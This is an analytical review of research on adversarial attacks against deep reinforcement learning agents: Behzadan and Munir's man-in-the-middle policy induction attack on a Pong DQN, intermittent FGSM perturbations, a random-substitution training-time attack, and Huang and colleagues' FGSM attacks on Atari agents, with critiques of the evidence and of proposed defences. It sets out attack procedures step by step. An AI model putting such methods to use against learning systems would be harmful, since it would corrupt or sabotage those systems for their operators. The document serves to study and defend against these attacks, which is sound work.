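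The average team reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and the win rate fell from 98.9% to 0% (a table in the paper gives the original win rate as 99.8%). The victim typically left its team at the start, hid until the others were almost defeated, and then walked towards the enemy. The perturbation cut the reward by 10.62, nearly as much as taking direct control of the unit, which cut it by 10.65.

But the win rate overstates how much the perturbation method contributed. When Lin and colleagues made the victim act at random, the team won only 3.4% of its games, so losing one useful unit out of five is apparently enough to lose the battle. JSMA with a fixed step of 0.9 also brought the win rate to 0%. The advantages of the dynamic step are mainly a slightly lower reward and, for the same choice of target actions, a smaller perturbation.

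The experiments also support the action-gap condition, since the search sometimes failed when the target's Q-value was too far below that of the original action. Lin and colleagues therefore penalised such targets while training the adversary's policy, and the average L1 size of the perturbation fell from 9.01 to 8.33. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later attacked observations on the same map and reduced QMIX's win rate from 100% to 9.38%. Agents with the same network structure but trained by MAPPO, which does not choose actions by Q-value, still won 65.62% of the time, and the paper suggests that the difference came from the training process.

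A perturbation with an L1 norm of 8.33 can push four features from one end of their range to the other. A person wouldn't see the change, because the observations are not images. A program that checked the observations might well detect it, since some StarCraft features take only certain values and the main experiment treated them all as continuous. Lin and colleagues repeated the attack on the continuous features alone and saw no major difference in performance, so a check for impossible values would not have been enough to stop it.

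## Inducing a losing policy in a Pong agent, 2017

In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir tried to make a DQN learn an adversary's chosen policy by altering its observations during training. They call this a policy induction attack. The DQN was learning to play Pong, and they wanted it to learn a losing policy.

### Preparing the attack

This is a black-box adversary, who knows the input format and the reward function but not the victim's weights or architecture. Behzadan and Munir think such an adversary could infer some of the missing information. If the reward function were also unknown, inverse reinforcement learning could infer it from the agent's behaviour. The type of input also hints at the architecture, since an agent that learns from images probably uses a convolutional network. Their survey of the field, *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), describes the same attack with an adversary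 who knows the architecture and the training algorithm. That is closer to what they tested, because the second network in their transfer experiment had an architecture similar to the victim's.

Before the victim starts training, the adversary trains its own DQN on a reward of its choosing. In the Pong experiment, this reward was the negated game score, so the DQN learned to lose. The trained DQN's policy is the adversarial policy $\pi_{adv}$. The adversary also creates a replica of the victim, another DQN with random initial weights.

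The attacker can't see the victim's weights, so it uses the replica in their place and relies on the attack transferring to the victim. Papernot and colleagues introduced this method in 2016 for image classifiers, where the attacker trains the replica on both observed and synthetic examples. A man in the middle doesn't need synthetic examples, because it intercepts everything the victim learns from.

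### One step of the attack

Once the victim begins to play, the adversary repeats the following cycle at every observation. Primes mark the replica's networks, and $\hat Q'$ is the replica's target network.

1. The adversary records the victim's state $s_t$, its action $a_t$, the reward $r_t$ and the true next state $s_{t+1}$.
2. It looks up the action that its losing policy would take in the true next state, $a_{adv}=\pi_{adv}(s_{t+1})$.
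3. It computes a perturbation $\delta_{t+1}$ that gives this action the highest value on the replica, so that $\arg\max_a\hat Q'(s_{t+1}+\delta_{t+1},a)=a_{adv}$.
4. It trains the replica on this step, with the altered next state in place of the true one.
5. It passes the altered state to the victim.

At fixed intervals, the adversary also copies the replica's main network into the replica's target network. It does not alter states that end the episode.

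As printed, the algorithm omits the discount factor and trains the replica only on the latest step, whereas the victim learns from random batches of its replay memory. These may be simplifications, since the replica in the experiment was itself a DQN. A more important difference is that in step 3 the adversary computes the perturbation on the replica's target network, while the victim chooses its actions with its own main network. These networks differ because the replica is a separate network and because a target network is a slightly old copy of the main one.

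### How the altered frames get into the learning

Because the victim is still learning, it also stores each altered observation in its replay memory. The observation serves first as the next state in the training target for the action just taken, and then as the current state for the following action.

Behzadan and Munir argue that if the adversary can craft both states so that the squared error in the training loss is smallest for a particular action, the victim will learn to prefer that action. This argument is rather loose, because a small error means that training barely changes the estimate, which would preserve a preference for the action more than create one. Their algorithm only makes the adversary's action look best in the next state, and doesn't search for states that minimize the error.

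This may not corrupt the training target much, because the target contains only the highest Q-value in the next state and doesn't record which action has it. As a made-up example, suppose the ball is heading for the top of the screen and the victim's target network values the next state at 0.60 for up, 0.55 for down and 0.40 for standing still. The adversary wants the victim to move down, and its perturbation changes the first two values to 0.54 and 0.58. With no reward at this step and $\gamma=0.99$, the training target falls only slightly, from 0.594 to 0.574, even though the preferred action has changed from up to down.

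The victim then moves down, misses the ball and loses the point, so the position was worth close to −1 given how the victim was going to play it. But training has credited the previous action with 0.574. The victim therefore learns to overvalue moves that lead to positions where the adversary will mislead it, which causes most of the harm.

The true reward works against the attack. When the victim loses the point, training lowers the value of going down in that altered state, so a fixed perturbation would gradually stop working. But the adversary recomputes its perturbations on a replica that is learning the same correction, so the victim has to unlearn a new mistake each time. Only an experiment can settle whether the victim corrects itself faster than the adversary adapts. Correction is harder for an agent that keeps losing, because its memory fills with lost points and it has few examples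 of good play to learn from.

### The Pong set-up

Behzadan and Munir used a Python version of Pong with a modest rule-based opponent and some adjustments for training delays. The game supplied the screen eight times a second, along with the score. The victim received stacks of four 80 by 80 frames and had three actions. Its network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The victim chose all its actions at random at first, and the share of random actions fell as training went on.

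They also write that the victim trained its network after every 50,000 observations. That would be only 30 rounds of training in 1.5 million observations, so they may mean that training began after the first 50,000.

Without an attack, the agent needed about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours on a rented cloud server, to reach a winning average of 51%. After two weeks of training, it won more than 80%. At 16 hours, the agent therefore played only about as well as a modest opponent, and the results might not carry over to a strong player.

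The adversary could alter all four frames of a state, including the three already in the agent's memory. At 8 Hz, a live adversary would have 125 milliseconds to compute each perturbation, and Behzadan and Munir don't report how long their computations took.

### How often the perturbations worked

Before running the full attack, they checked that perturbations could control a Q-network. They copied the victim's target network at regular intervals during training and drew 100 random pairs of consecutive states from the replay memory, so that the states were ones that could occur in the game. They then altered the second state of each pair, and counted an attempt as a success if it made the network prefer a randomly chosen action other than its current best.

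JSMA succeeded every time, at every stage of training, though with 100 attempts the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. FGSM with a fixed perturbation limit became less successful as training progressed, by about one percentage point per 100,000 observations, or about 15 points over a run of 1.5 million.

Behzadan and Munir don't explain the decline. One possibility is that training widened the gaps between Q-values faster than it steepened the gradients. FGSM would then fail more often because its perturbation size is limited, while JSMA could compensate by changing more pixels. They don't report how many pixels JSMA changed, so its perturbations could have grown steadily over training while its success rate stayed at 100%. It is therefore hard to tell whether JSMA was the better method or was just less constrained.

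In the first test, the adversary had full access to the network it was attacking. The full attack is black-box, so it depends on perturbations made for one network also working on a different one. To measure this, the researchers trained another Q-network with a similar architecture on the same replay memory and showed it the altered states from the first test. More than 70% of the perturbations from both methods also affected this network.

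The 70% figure is hard to interpret because "affected" could mean either that the second network chose the action the adversary wanted, which the policy induction attack requires, or only that it changed its action. With three actions available, a network that responded to altered frames by choosing at random would change its action about 67% of the time and choose the intended action about 33% of the time. The result is therefore quite strong if Behzadan and Munir counted only intended actions, but barely above chance if they counted any change. A comparison with random noise of the same size would have helped in either case, but they don't report one.

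The conditions also favoured transfer, because the two networks had learned from identical recordings and so matched about as closely as an adversary could expect. An intruder who arrived halfway through training would have missed half the recordings, so its replica would at first be a poorer match.

### What the 70% refers to

The 70% figure is the share of individual perturbations that carried over from one network to another in a separate transfer test, which involved no Pong play and no learning from altered frames. Behzadan and Munir use it in this sense in their 2018 survey. Later summaries sometimes give it as if it were the attack's success rate. For example, Ilahi and colleagues describe the method for manipulating a DQN's policy and then say that Behzadan and Munir "show a success rate of 70%" when adversarial examples transfer between models. The statement about transfer is correct,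 but a reader could easily conclude that the attack induced the losing policy 70% of the time.

The full attack's result is a graph of the victim's reward over time, not a success rate. We can't derive a success rate from the transfer figure either, because a wrong move's effect on the reward depends on when it happens.

### The victim's falling reward

The full attack used JSMA. The replica learned alongside the victim, and at every observation the adversary altered the state so that the replica would choose the losing policy's action. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the victim kept losing until the experiment ended.

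Behzadan and Munir measure the reward as the difference between the current game score and the average score, and give no win rate for the attacked agent. In *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), they describe the reward in the same experiment as an average per episode. They report there that the two curves diverged after 12 epochs, and take the inverse, 1/12 or 0.083, as the DQN's vulnerability. This measures how soon the attack began to work but not how much damage it did. They don't define an epoch, so we can't convert 12 epochs into frames or games.

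The 2018 survey claims that the adversary can steer the agent to an always-losing policy in almost as many training steps as the agent would normally need to reach its best performance. The original paper supports only the weaker claim that an agent trained under this attack did much worse than one trained without it.

The victim's much worse performance does not establish that it learned the adversary's policy, because the adversary was still altering every frame when Behzadan and Munir measured the reward. The victim might have learned to lose, or it might have learned a sensible policy and been misled at each step, in which case its play could improve once the adversary left. Behzadan and Munir could have distinguished these possibilities by letting the trained victim play on unaltered frames, but they report no such test.

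The choice of Pong makes the problem worse, because losing at Pong takes no skill. An agent that had learned nothing would also lose, so the score can't distinguish a victim that follows the adversary's policy from one that just plays badly. The paper's threat model, however, allows the adversary to induce an arbitrary policy, and its introduction gives the example of making a drone collide with things on purpose. To support that claim, Behzadan and Munir would need to show that the victim's actions matched those of $\pi_{adv}$, or induce a policy that an agent couldn't produce just by playing badly.

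It is also unclear how much of the damage required the replica and the crafted perturbations, rather than just less reliable frames. There is some evidence that crafting the perturbations matters. According to Behzadan and Munir's survey, Jernej Kos and Dawn Song found that FGSM degraded the performance of agents training on Pong significantly more than random perturbations did. But those agents used A3C, which learns a policy alongside its value estimates, and the attack began only after they had learned to play well.

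The result comes from one game and one architecture, and Behzadan and Munir describe a single attacked agent with no repeated runs. DQN training is noisy, so two unattacked agents can also end up with different rewards. A steady losing trend is probably more than chance, though I would not quantify that from one run.

The division into initialization and exploitation has lasted better than the details of the attack, and Wu and colleagues still use it in 2025 as their general description of attacks on observations. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, from the same year, shows that a training-time adversary doesn't need a replica if its changes don't have to be small. The attacker shuffles the states at random, so the victim sees one state in place of another throughout training and learns a good policy for an environment that doesn't exist. The attacker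 needs neither the victim's weights nor exact knowledge of how the environment behaves.

### A limit without a value

Behzadan and Munir require the magnitude of each perturbation to be below $\epsilon$, but they don't give $\epsilon$ a value or specify a norm or pixel scale. They also don't state the fixed limit used for FGSM. Readers therefore can't tell how much damage the attack did for a given perturbation size, or compare it with later attacks on that basis.

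The full attack uses JSMA, which can turn a pixel from black to white. A cap of a few grey levels per pixel would rule out such a change, but a cap on the total change might allow it. The paper doesn't specify the norm, so we can't tell whether the perturbations in its main experiment satisfied its own constraint.

Ilahi and colleagues write that controlling the amplitude of FGSM and JSMA kept the perturbations imperceptible. Behzadan and Munir report no test of whether the perturbations could be seen or detected, and sparse changes are easy to see on a background as plain as Pong's. The ball probably covers only a few pixels at this resolution, so a sparse perturbation could also erase part of it or draw something that looks like a second ball. The altered frame would then show a different situation, and an agent that moved its paddle in response would be reading the frame correctly.

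### Defences the authors rejected, and one they proposed

Behzadan and Munir consider two defences developed for image classifiers. One is adversarial training, in which the defender retrains a network on altered inputs so that it learns to handle them. They object that this only forces an attacker to use larger perturbations, and that finding every possible adversarial example would take too much computation. They also cite an argument by Papernot and colleagues that the retrained network will have new adversarial examples.

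The first objection is weaker than it looks. Behzadan and Munir's adversary has to keep its perturbations below $\epsilon$ to avoid detection, so a defence that pushes the necessary size above $\epsilon$ would defeat it. Later in 2017, they themselves wrote that no system can be completely secure and that the aim of security is to make successful attacks as costly as possible. By that standard, a defence should force the attacker to use larger perturbations. In their 2018 survey, they report several experiments in which agents retrained on perturbed observations became more resistant.

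The other defence, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first to make it less sensitive to small changes. Behzadan and Munir describe it, not quite accurately, as retraining on a dimensionally reduced data set. They reject it because Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2016 that attackers could get around it. They didn't try either defence on their Pong agent, so their case against both comes entirely from work on classifiers.

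Behzadan and Munir's own proposal uses exploration, the random actions a learning agent takes to discover what works. A standard DQN explores less as training goes on, which helps the adversary because an agent that has stopped exploring will nearly always take the action the altered frame is meant to induce. Under their adaptive scheme, the chance of a random action can rise again when performance drops. A victim that started losing would then try other actions in the altered states and learn from the true rewards which were better.

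The scheme would need a lot of randomness to weaken the adversary's control much. If every perturbation works and the victim picks evenly among three actions when it explores, a victim that acts at random half the time still takes the adversary's action two times in three. To reduce that to one in two, it would have to act at random 75% of the time, and an agent that plays Pong like that will lose anyway while it is learning. An adversary who only wanted to prevent the victim from playing well might be satisfied with that. Exploration also doesn't protect an agent that has finished training and always takes its best action, unless exploring during training led it to learn more robust Q-values.

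They also suggest looking for regular patterns in the perturbations across space and time, so that the preprocessing software could remove the perturbations before the agent learns from them. Both ideas were conjectures in January 2017. *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (2018) tested a different form of exploration, adding noise to the network's weights during training, against both the policy induction attack and attacks on trained agents.

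## Learning while some observations are altered

The policy induction attack altered every observation, which a real adversary may not be able to do. In their second study (December 2017), Behzadan and Munir had the man in the middle alter each observation with a fixed probability $p$, to test whether a DQN that kept learning could adapt. They took the idea of an intermittent attack from Kos and Song's *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (2017), in which the adversary altered every tenth frame shown to an agent that had finished learning.

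This adversary used white-box FGSM against agents playing Breakout and Pong, starting once the agent's average score was at or near its best. It had no losing policy to teach. The perturbation threshold was 0.004. Behzadan and Munir don't give the pixel scale, but it almost certainly runs from 0 to 1, since their next paper on the subject sets the limit at 1/255. On that scale, the change is about one grey level, which a person watching the game would be very unlikely to see.

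### Which agents recovered

At $p=0.2$ and $p=0.4$, the agents' scores fell steadily and then climbed back towards their old level. At $p=0.8$ and $p=1.0$, the scores had not recovered when the experiment ended, though they might have in a longer run. The pattern was the same in both games. An engineer watching the training curve would have noticed the fall even at the lower rates, so a perturbation that nobody can see in the frame can still be detected from the score.

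Behzadan and Munir also let the attacked agents play on clean frames, a test missing from their first study. The agents that had recovered played almost as well as the original. Those trained at 0.8 and 1.0 played much worse even with the adversary gone, so the attack had damaged what they had learned and was not just misleading them frame by frame. (The agent at 1.0 had also seen no clean frame since the attack began, which may account for part of its poor play.)

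The title of *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* refers to a further test, in which the adversary used FGSM at the same threshold to alter every frame shown to the agents after training. The agents that had trained under attack scored higher than an ordinary DQN, but the improvement was modest. Zhang and colleagues read the results as showing that the score in Pong under attack rose from −21, the lowest possible, to −5, where the highest possible is +21.

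Even that improvement may depend on the attack being FGSM. Zhang and colleagues trained DQNs with half their frames under attack, then tested them against ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. In Pong, the agent scored 10.1 on clean frames, compared with 21.0 for an ordinary DQN, and −21 under attack. In BankHeist, it scored 1,126 on clean frames and 9.4 under attack, while the ordinary DQN scored 1,308 and 56.4. These agents therefore did worse in normal play and no better against the stronger attack, which is part of the case for regularising the network instead. The retest wasn't an exact replication of Behzadan and Munir's experiment, because it used a variant of DQN and an attack rate of 0.5, which they never tried.

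Kos and Song had already seen a hint of this problem when they altered a single Pong frame by varying amounts in two directions and mapped which action the network preferred at each point. The regions belonging to different actions were small and jumbled, and retraining on altered frames seemed to break them up further. Such an agent can learn to withstand FGSM's single step, yet PGD can still find a small change that switches its action.

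### The replay memory and the turning point

Behzadan and Munir attribute the turning point to the contents of the replay memory. When the attack starts, the memory holds only clean experience, and altered observations enter it gradually. They suggest that the agent can't adapt until the random batches it learns from contain enough altered observations to represent the new conditions. They offer this as an intuitive interpretation and ran no test of it, such as changing the size of the memory.

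It also explains only half of the result. Altered experience builds up fastest at $p=1.0$, so the agent there should reach the critical amount first and recover soonest. With a memory of 50,000 steps, 25,000 steps of attack would alter about 10% of the stored observations at $p=0.2$ and 50% at $p=1.0$, yet the agent at $p=0.2$ is the one that recovered.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, looked at the clean experience instead. They split the expected training error into a part from clean steps and a part from altered ones, which biases it. For the bias to shrink, they argue, the agent must become more and more likely to draw clean steps from its memory. If it samples the memory evenly, they reduce this to a requirement that clean steps outnumber altered ones:

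$$1-p>p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<0.5$$

They then repeated the four attack rates on CartPole, a simulation in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent recovered quickly at 0.2 and 0.4 but did not recover at 0.8 or 1.0. In the failed runs, the score peaked early and collapsed about 50,000 steps after the attack began, which is how long the agent takes to overwrite its whole memory. This is fairly good evidence that old, unaltered experience had been sustaining the agent's performance.

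The threshold of 0.5 is less well supported. At a constant $p$, the clean share of the memory falls from 100% to $1-p$ and then stays there, so the requirement that clean steps become ever more likely is not met at any rate, including those at which agents recovered. Each stored step also contains two observations, the current one and the next. If the adversary alters them independently at $p=0.4$, only 36% of steps are entirely clean, yet agents still recovered. Neither study tried a rate between 0.4 and 0.8, so the experiments are consistent with a threshold anywhere in that range.

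There may not be a general threshold. Kos and Song retrained a Pong agent with every frame altered, at FGSM budgets of 0.001 and 0.005, and it regained good play. It also withstood FGSM perturbations much larger than those it had trained on. Their agent used A3C, which learns from its latest play and keeps no replay memory. The failure at $p=1.0$ could therefore be specific to DQNs, or Behzadan and Munir may have stopped training too early.

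### Random actions and noisy weights

The second study also compared two ways of exploring. One is epsilon-greedy, the standard DQN's occasional random actions. Papers usually write the probability of such an action, the exploration rate, as $\epsilon$, the same letter as the perturbation budget, but the two have nothing to do with each other. The alternative, NoisyNet, adds noise to the weights in the network's fully connected layers:

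$$w=\mu+\sigma\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is zero-mean random noise, and training adjusts both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, but the noise can change which action that is. The idea was originally used for exploration, not security. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) proposed a similar scheme to replace epsilon-greedy and reported that it could solve tasks with very rare rewards.

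At $p=0.2$ and 0.4, the epsilon-greedy agents' performance fell less, while the NoisyNet agents reached their low point and began to recover in fewer iterations. In the test on finished agents, epsilon-greedy did better in every case. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the epsilon-greedy agents had more altered observations to learn from because their decline lasted longer, but they left this for later work. They present these results as curves and mention no repeated runs, so small differences between the two methods could be due to chance.

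Their follow-up the next year, *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, found the opposite in agents that had finished training. Across three Atari games, with FGSM limited to 1/255, white-box attacks harmed NoisyNet less than an ordinary DQN in every game, and NoisyNet's advantage against black-box attacks was significant. NoisyNet was also harmed less when a black-box adversary ran the policy induction attack during training, and in the game Assault the attack hardly affected it. The paper doesn't discuss the conflict with the earlier result. The two studies used mostly different games, and neither trained enough agents to settle which method is safer.

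Behzadan and Munir expected weight noise to help by reducing transfer from the replica to the victim. They call this a "preliminary interpretation" of their results, which do not establish it. A network that is generally harder to mislead would also lose less under a black-box attack, and NoisyNet did resist the white-box attack better. To isolate transfer, they would have needed to count how many of the perturbations that worked on the replica also worked on the victim. They had done something close to this in their first Pong study, but here they compared only scores.

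Behzadan and Hsu tried a third way of exploring. Their agent favours the actions it rates lowest, since those are the ones a worst-case adversary would induce. Each action's weight depends on how far its Q-value lies below the best:

$$\zeta(s,a)=\frac{e^{(\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a))/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{(\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,b))/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ falls as training proceeds. For the invented Pong agent, with estimates of 1.31, 1.28 and 0.90, standing still gets a weight of 0.43 at $\tau=1$ and 0.96 at $\tau=0.1$. The agent thus practises the situations that follow a bad move without anyone altering its observations. In CartPole, a trained adversary did less harm to an agent trained this way than to an epsilon-greedy one, even though the adversary used more perturbations. However, CartPole has only two actions, and the paper reports no test of the method on images.

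### An attack that withholds the information

In the Atari experiments, the victim still received nearly all the information it needed to learn to play well, so it could in principle recover. The training-time attack in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* removes this information.

The paper assumes a finite set $\Omega$ of possible transition kernels, which are tables giving the probability of each next state for each state and action. The environment draws the true kernel $X$ at random. Throughout training, the attacker makes the victim see another kernel $Y$, also drawn at random. A victim that knew about a fixed substitution could reverse it, but a random one may leave the victim unable to work out $X$ even if it knows the attacker's whole method. The attacker tries to minimise the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much $Y$ reveals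 about $X$. The term "rate-distortion" comes from the branch of information theory that studies the trade-off between information and distortion.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the victim's regret $R$, the value it loses compared with an agent that knows the true kernel:

$$R\ge\Delta P_e,\qquad H(P_e)+P_e\log_2|\Omega|\ge H(X)-I(X;Y)$$

$P_e$ is the chance that even the best possible guess at $X$ is wrong, $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\Delta$ is the smallest loss in value from a wrong policy. (The paper writes $\epsilon$ for $\Delta$, but it is not a perturbation budget.) With six equally likely kernels and a $Y$ that reveals nothing, the second inequality implies that $P_e$ is at least 63%, and its actual value is five in six.

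This holds whatever defence the victim uses, but only under the theorem's assumptions, and the proof doesn't cover DQNs. Each possible kernel must have a different best policy, and the victim must plan from a model of the environment and fix its policy before acting in the true environment. In a planning example with three states and two possible kernels, the regret was 44.3% of the best achievable value.

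It also does not account for what the victim could learn from its rewards. The simplest version of the attack, which randomly shuffles states, does not change the rewards. In the paper's demonstration, the rewards lie between 1.0 and 1.3 in one state, between 2.0 and 2.3 in another and between 3.0 and 3.3 in the last. A victim that knew these ranges could identify the true state from its reward and undo the shuffle. An attacker who could also falsify rewards would be able to prevent this, but a man in the middle who can alter only observations cannot. Four of the five training-time backdoor attacks listed in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) alter rewards.

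The evidence on DQNs comes from one experiment in CartPole, where an observation consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The attacker chooses between two disturbances with equal probability, one that leaves the observation unchanged and one that shifts its four numbers by −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3. The attacker keeps the same disturbance for the whole of training, so the victim learns nothing about which one was chosen. The regret was higher than under a deterministic attack.

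This attack isn't designed to be imperceptible. The paper's budget limits the average cost of replacing one kernel with another, but not how far any single observation may move. If angles are in radians, as they normally are in CartPole, a shift of 0.3 is about 17 degrees, and an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12. An upright pole would appear to have fallen already, which a simple range check would catch. An agent that could adapt after training could probably also identify the disturbance within a few observations and switch to the matching policy.

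## Gradient-sign attacks on trained Atari agents, 2017

Once an agent has finished learning, an adversary can no longer teach it to lose but can still mislead it at every step. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, published in February 2017, Sandy Huang and four colleagues ran FGSM against trained Atari agents, measured the effect on their scores, and compared DQNs with agents trained by other methods.

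Some surveys confuse this study with the policy induction attack published the month before. Ilahi and colleagues incorrectly write that Huang and colleagues used Behzadan and Munir's attack. Huang and colleagues did not teach the victim a losing policy, train a replica alongside it, or attack it during training. They mention the earlier work as a report on interference with training, and call their own the first study of adversarial examples shown to a reinforcement learner at test time. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), correctly describes their method as FGSM with a softmax over the Q-values.

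Accounts also vary on who first exposed the weakness. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) credits Huang and colleagues. Before them, Behzadan and Munir had shown that FGSM could change a DQN's preferred action, but they had not measured how this affected a fully trained agent's score.

### The agents and the test

Huang and colleagues trained agents on four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three algorithms: DQN, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO adjusts a policy's action probabilities directly and limits how far each update can move them. A3C, the algorithm in Kos and Song's experiments, learns from many copies of the agent playing in parallel. Both are policy-gradient methods whose networks output a probability for each action, while a DQN outputs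 a Q-value for each action.

All the agents had the same network design, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units, and took the same input of four 84 by 84 frames scaled from 0 to 1, so any difference in vulnerability must come from how they learned or how they turned outputs into actions.

For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five networks from different random weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. For some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one network qualified. They then attacked these agents with the L-infinity, L2 and L1 versions of FGSM at several perturbation budgets, and averaged each score over ten runs.

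### Large losses from small budgets

Every algorithm was vulnerable on every game. In many cases, an L-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. The L1 attack did the most damage at equal $\epsilon$, as expected from the way the budgets were set. Huang and colleagues present the scores only in graphs, so it is hard to tell exactly how much each agent's score fell.

They also don't compare FGSM with random noise of the same size, so their results alone can't show that the direction of the perturbation matters. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, reran the attack with this control and found that direction matters a great deal. At an L-infinity budget of 0.0002, the attack lowered a DQN's average Pong score from 21 to −10, while random noise within the same budget left it at 21.

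In two Pong examples from Huang and colleagues, a DQN chooses a good action on the true input but misses the ball and loses the point when the input is perturbed. The L-infinity perturbation in one example is too faint to see, while the L1 perturbation in the other adds a false ball below the real one. FGSM contains no model of a ball, but under an L1 constraint it changes the pixels with the steepest gradients, and a network that has learned to track a ball responds strongly to a bright spot.

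The second example is weak evidence that the network misreads images, because a person shown two balls might also follow the wrong one. Huang and colleagues recommend the L1 attack only when the change doesn't have to be imperceptible, although they write in their abstract that the perturbations do not interfere with human perception.

### A perturbation that rounding removes

A budget of 0.001 is only about a quarter of a grey level. Huang and colleagues note that the altered inputs become indistinguishable from the originals when converted to 8-bit images. They mean this as a sign of how subtle the attack is, but it also raises doubt about whether anyone could carry it out. If the pixels start at whole grey levels, rounding restores the original image, leaving no change for a viewer or the agent to detect.

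This suggests that a man in the middle on a link carrying 8-bit greyscale frames could not deliver the 0.001 attack, although Huang and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. An adversary who could write to the preprocessed numbers, which can hold fractions of a level, could deliver it, but writing to them is a much deeper intrusion than tapping a video feed.

In the colour feed, raising a pixel's blue value by two levels raises its luminance by about 0.23 of a level, close to what the attack needs, because the usual formula for luminance gives blue a weight of about 0.11. If the preprocessing keeps fractions, some of that change could reach the network. If it rounds the finished frame to 8 bits, as programs often do to save memory, the change disappears. Huang and colleagues did not test an attack through the raw feed.

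Goodfellow and colleagues held that a classifier should ignore changes too small to record. By that standard, the 0.001 result is strong evidence that these networks are fragile, but it is much weaker evidence of a practical attack.

Rounding pixel values to whole numbers has also caused problems for attacks on image classifiers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner observe that rounding rarely affects FGSM at a budget of 0.1, but that they couldn't ignore it for the much smaller perturbations their own method finds. They therefore count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019), Bu, Duan and colleagues tested 20 attack tools and found that converting the images back to whole numbers made 14 of them less successful. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack,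 with the tool's default settings, fell from 100% to 10%.

FGSM is among the easiest attacks to correct for rounding. At a budget of 0.3, it lost only 0.03% of its successes to rounding, and at 76/255, a whole number of grey levels, it lost none. An experimenter can avoid the problem by setting the budget in whole levels, as Behzadan and Munir did in 2018 with a limit of 1/255. Others have continued to use fractions of a level. Sun and colleagues used budgets of at most 0.001 against ordinary DQNs, and *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attacks Pong agents with pixel values that stay within the valid range but need not be whole levels.

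A defender can also round deliberately. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes reducing the colour depth of input images as an effective defence, and finds that it helps when the perturbation is small. Rounding the processed frames to whole grey levels would barely affect a DQN and would stop the L-infinity attack at 0.001.

Rounding would not stop a slightly larger perturbation. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a DQN's Pong score fell from 20.5 to between −18.3 and −21.0 under eight gradient-based attacks with a noise level of 0.004, about one grey level if pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise at that level only lowered the score to 19.9. Since a change of one grey level is still very hard to see, the doubt about rounding applies more to the 0.001 figure than to the general finding. The L1 attack also survives rounding because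 it pushes pixels to the ends of their range, but this makes it visible.

### Why DQNs lost more

Huang and colleagues found the DQNs more susceptible than the TRPO and A3C agents, especially to L-infinity perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They don't explain the difference. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the learning algorithm from that of the amount of training, which probably differed greatly between the agents.

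Huang and colleagues trained each TRPO and A3C agent for 200 million steps. They trained the DQNs for two days and don't give the number of steps. The DQNs in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* took up to three days to train for 10 million steps. The hardware and code differed, but if the speeds were at all similar, Huang and colleagues' DQNs had a small fraction of the TRPO and A3C agents' experience. Choosing the best networks within each group doesn't correct for this difference.

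The 2021 study has a similar imbalance, with 10 million steps for DQN and 40 million for A2C, the synchronous version of A3C. Its DQN scored only 2,252 on clean frames of BeamRider, and random noise at a level of 0.014 cut this to 976. The A2C agent scored 15,222 on clean frames and 14,939 with the noise. DQNs may be more fragile, or this one may not have learned the game well.

There are also reasons to expect a real difference between the algorithms. Sun and colleagues point out that training a DQN reduces the error in its value estimates but does nothing to push the values of different actions apart. Training an image classifier, by contrast, rewards it for raising the correct label's score well above the others. They ran the same 100-step PGD attack, with randomly chosen target outputs, on a Pong DQN and on an image classifier with a similar architecture. At a budget of 0.005, the attack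 produced the target output 100% of the time on the DQN and 15% on the classifier.

This comparison doesn't include a policy-gradient agent, but the argument extends to one fairly naturally. If a wrong move in Pong can be corrected on the next frame, the true Q-values of up and down are close together, and an accurate DQN will have a small action gap. A policy-gradient network, however, can give 99% probability to an action that is only slightly better. A3C includes a term that discourages such certainty, so it is an open question how far apart its outputs end up.

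How the agents choose actions could also matter. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change in its Q-values can make it take a different action. A policy that samples actions from its probabilities changes more gradually. If a perturbation lowers the probability of going up from 51% to 49%, the agent plays almost exactly as before.

The softmax used in crafting the perturbations is unlikely to explain the DQNs' vulnerability. It should make the attack on them weaker than it could be, because it uses part of the perturbation on actions that have little chance of overtaking the best one. Sun and colleagues' own attack, which learns over many games which action to induce, reduced the DQN's Pong score to −21 at the same budget of 0.0002, so the earlier method had not found the worst case. Tekgul and colleagues noticed another inefficiency when they ran FGSM on a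 Pong DQN. The gradient was exactly zero in some patches of the frame, so the attack left those patches unchanged.

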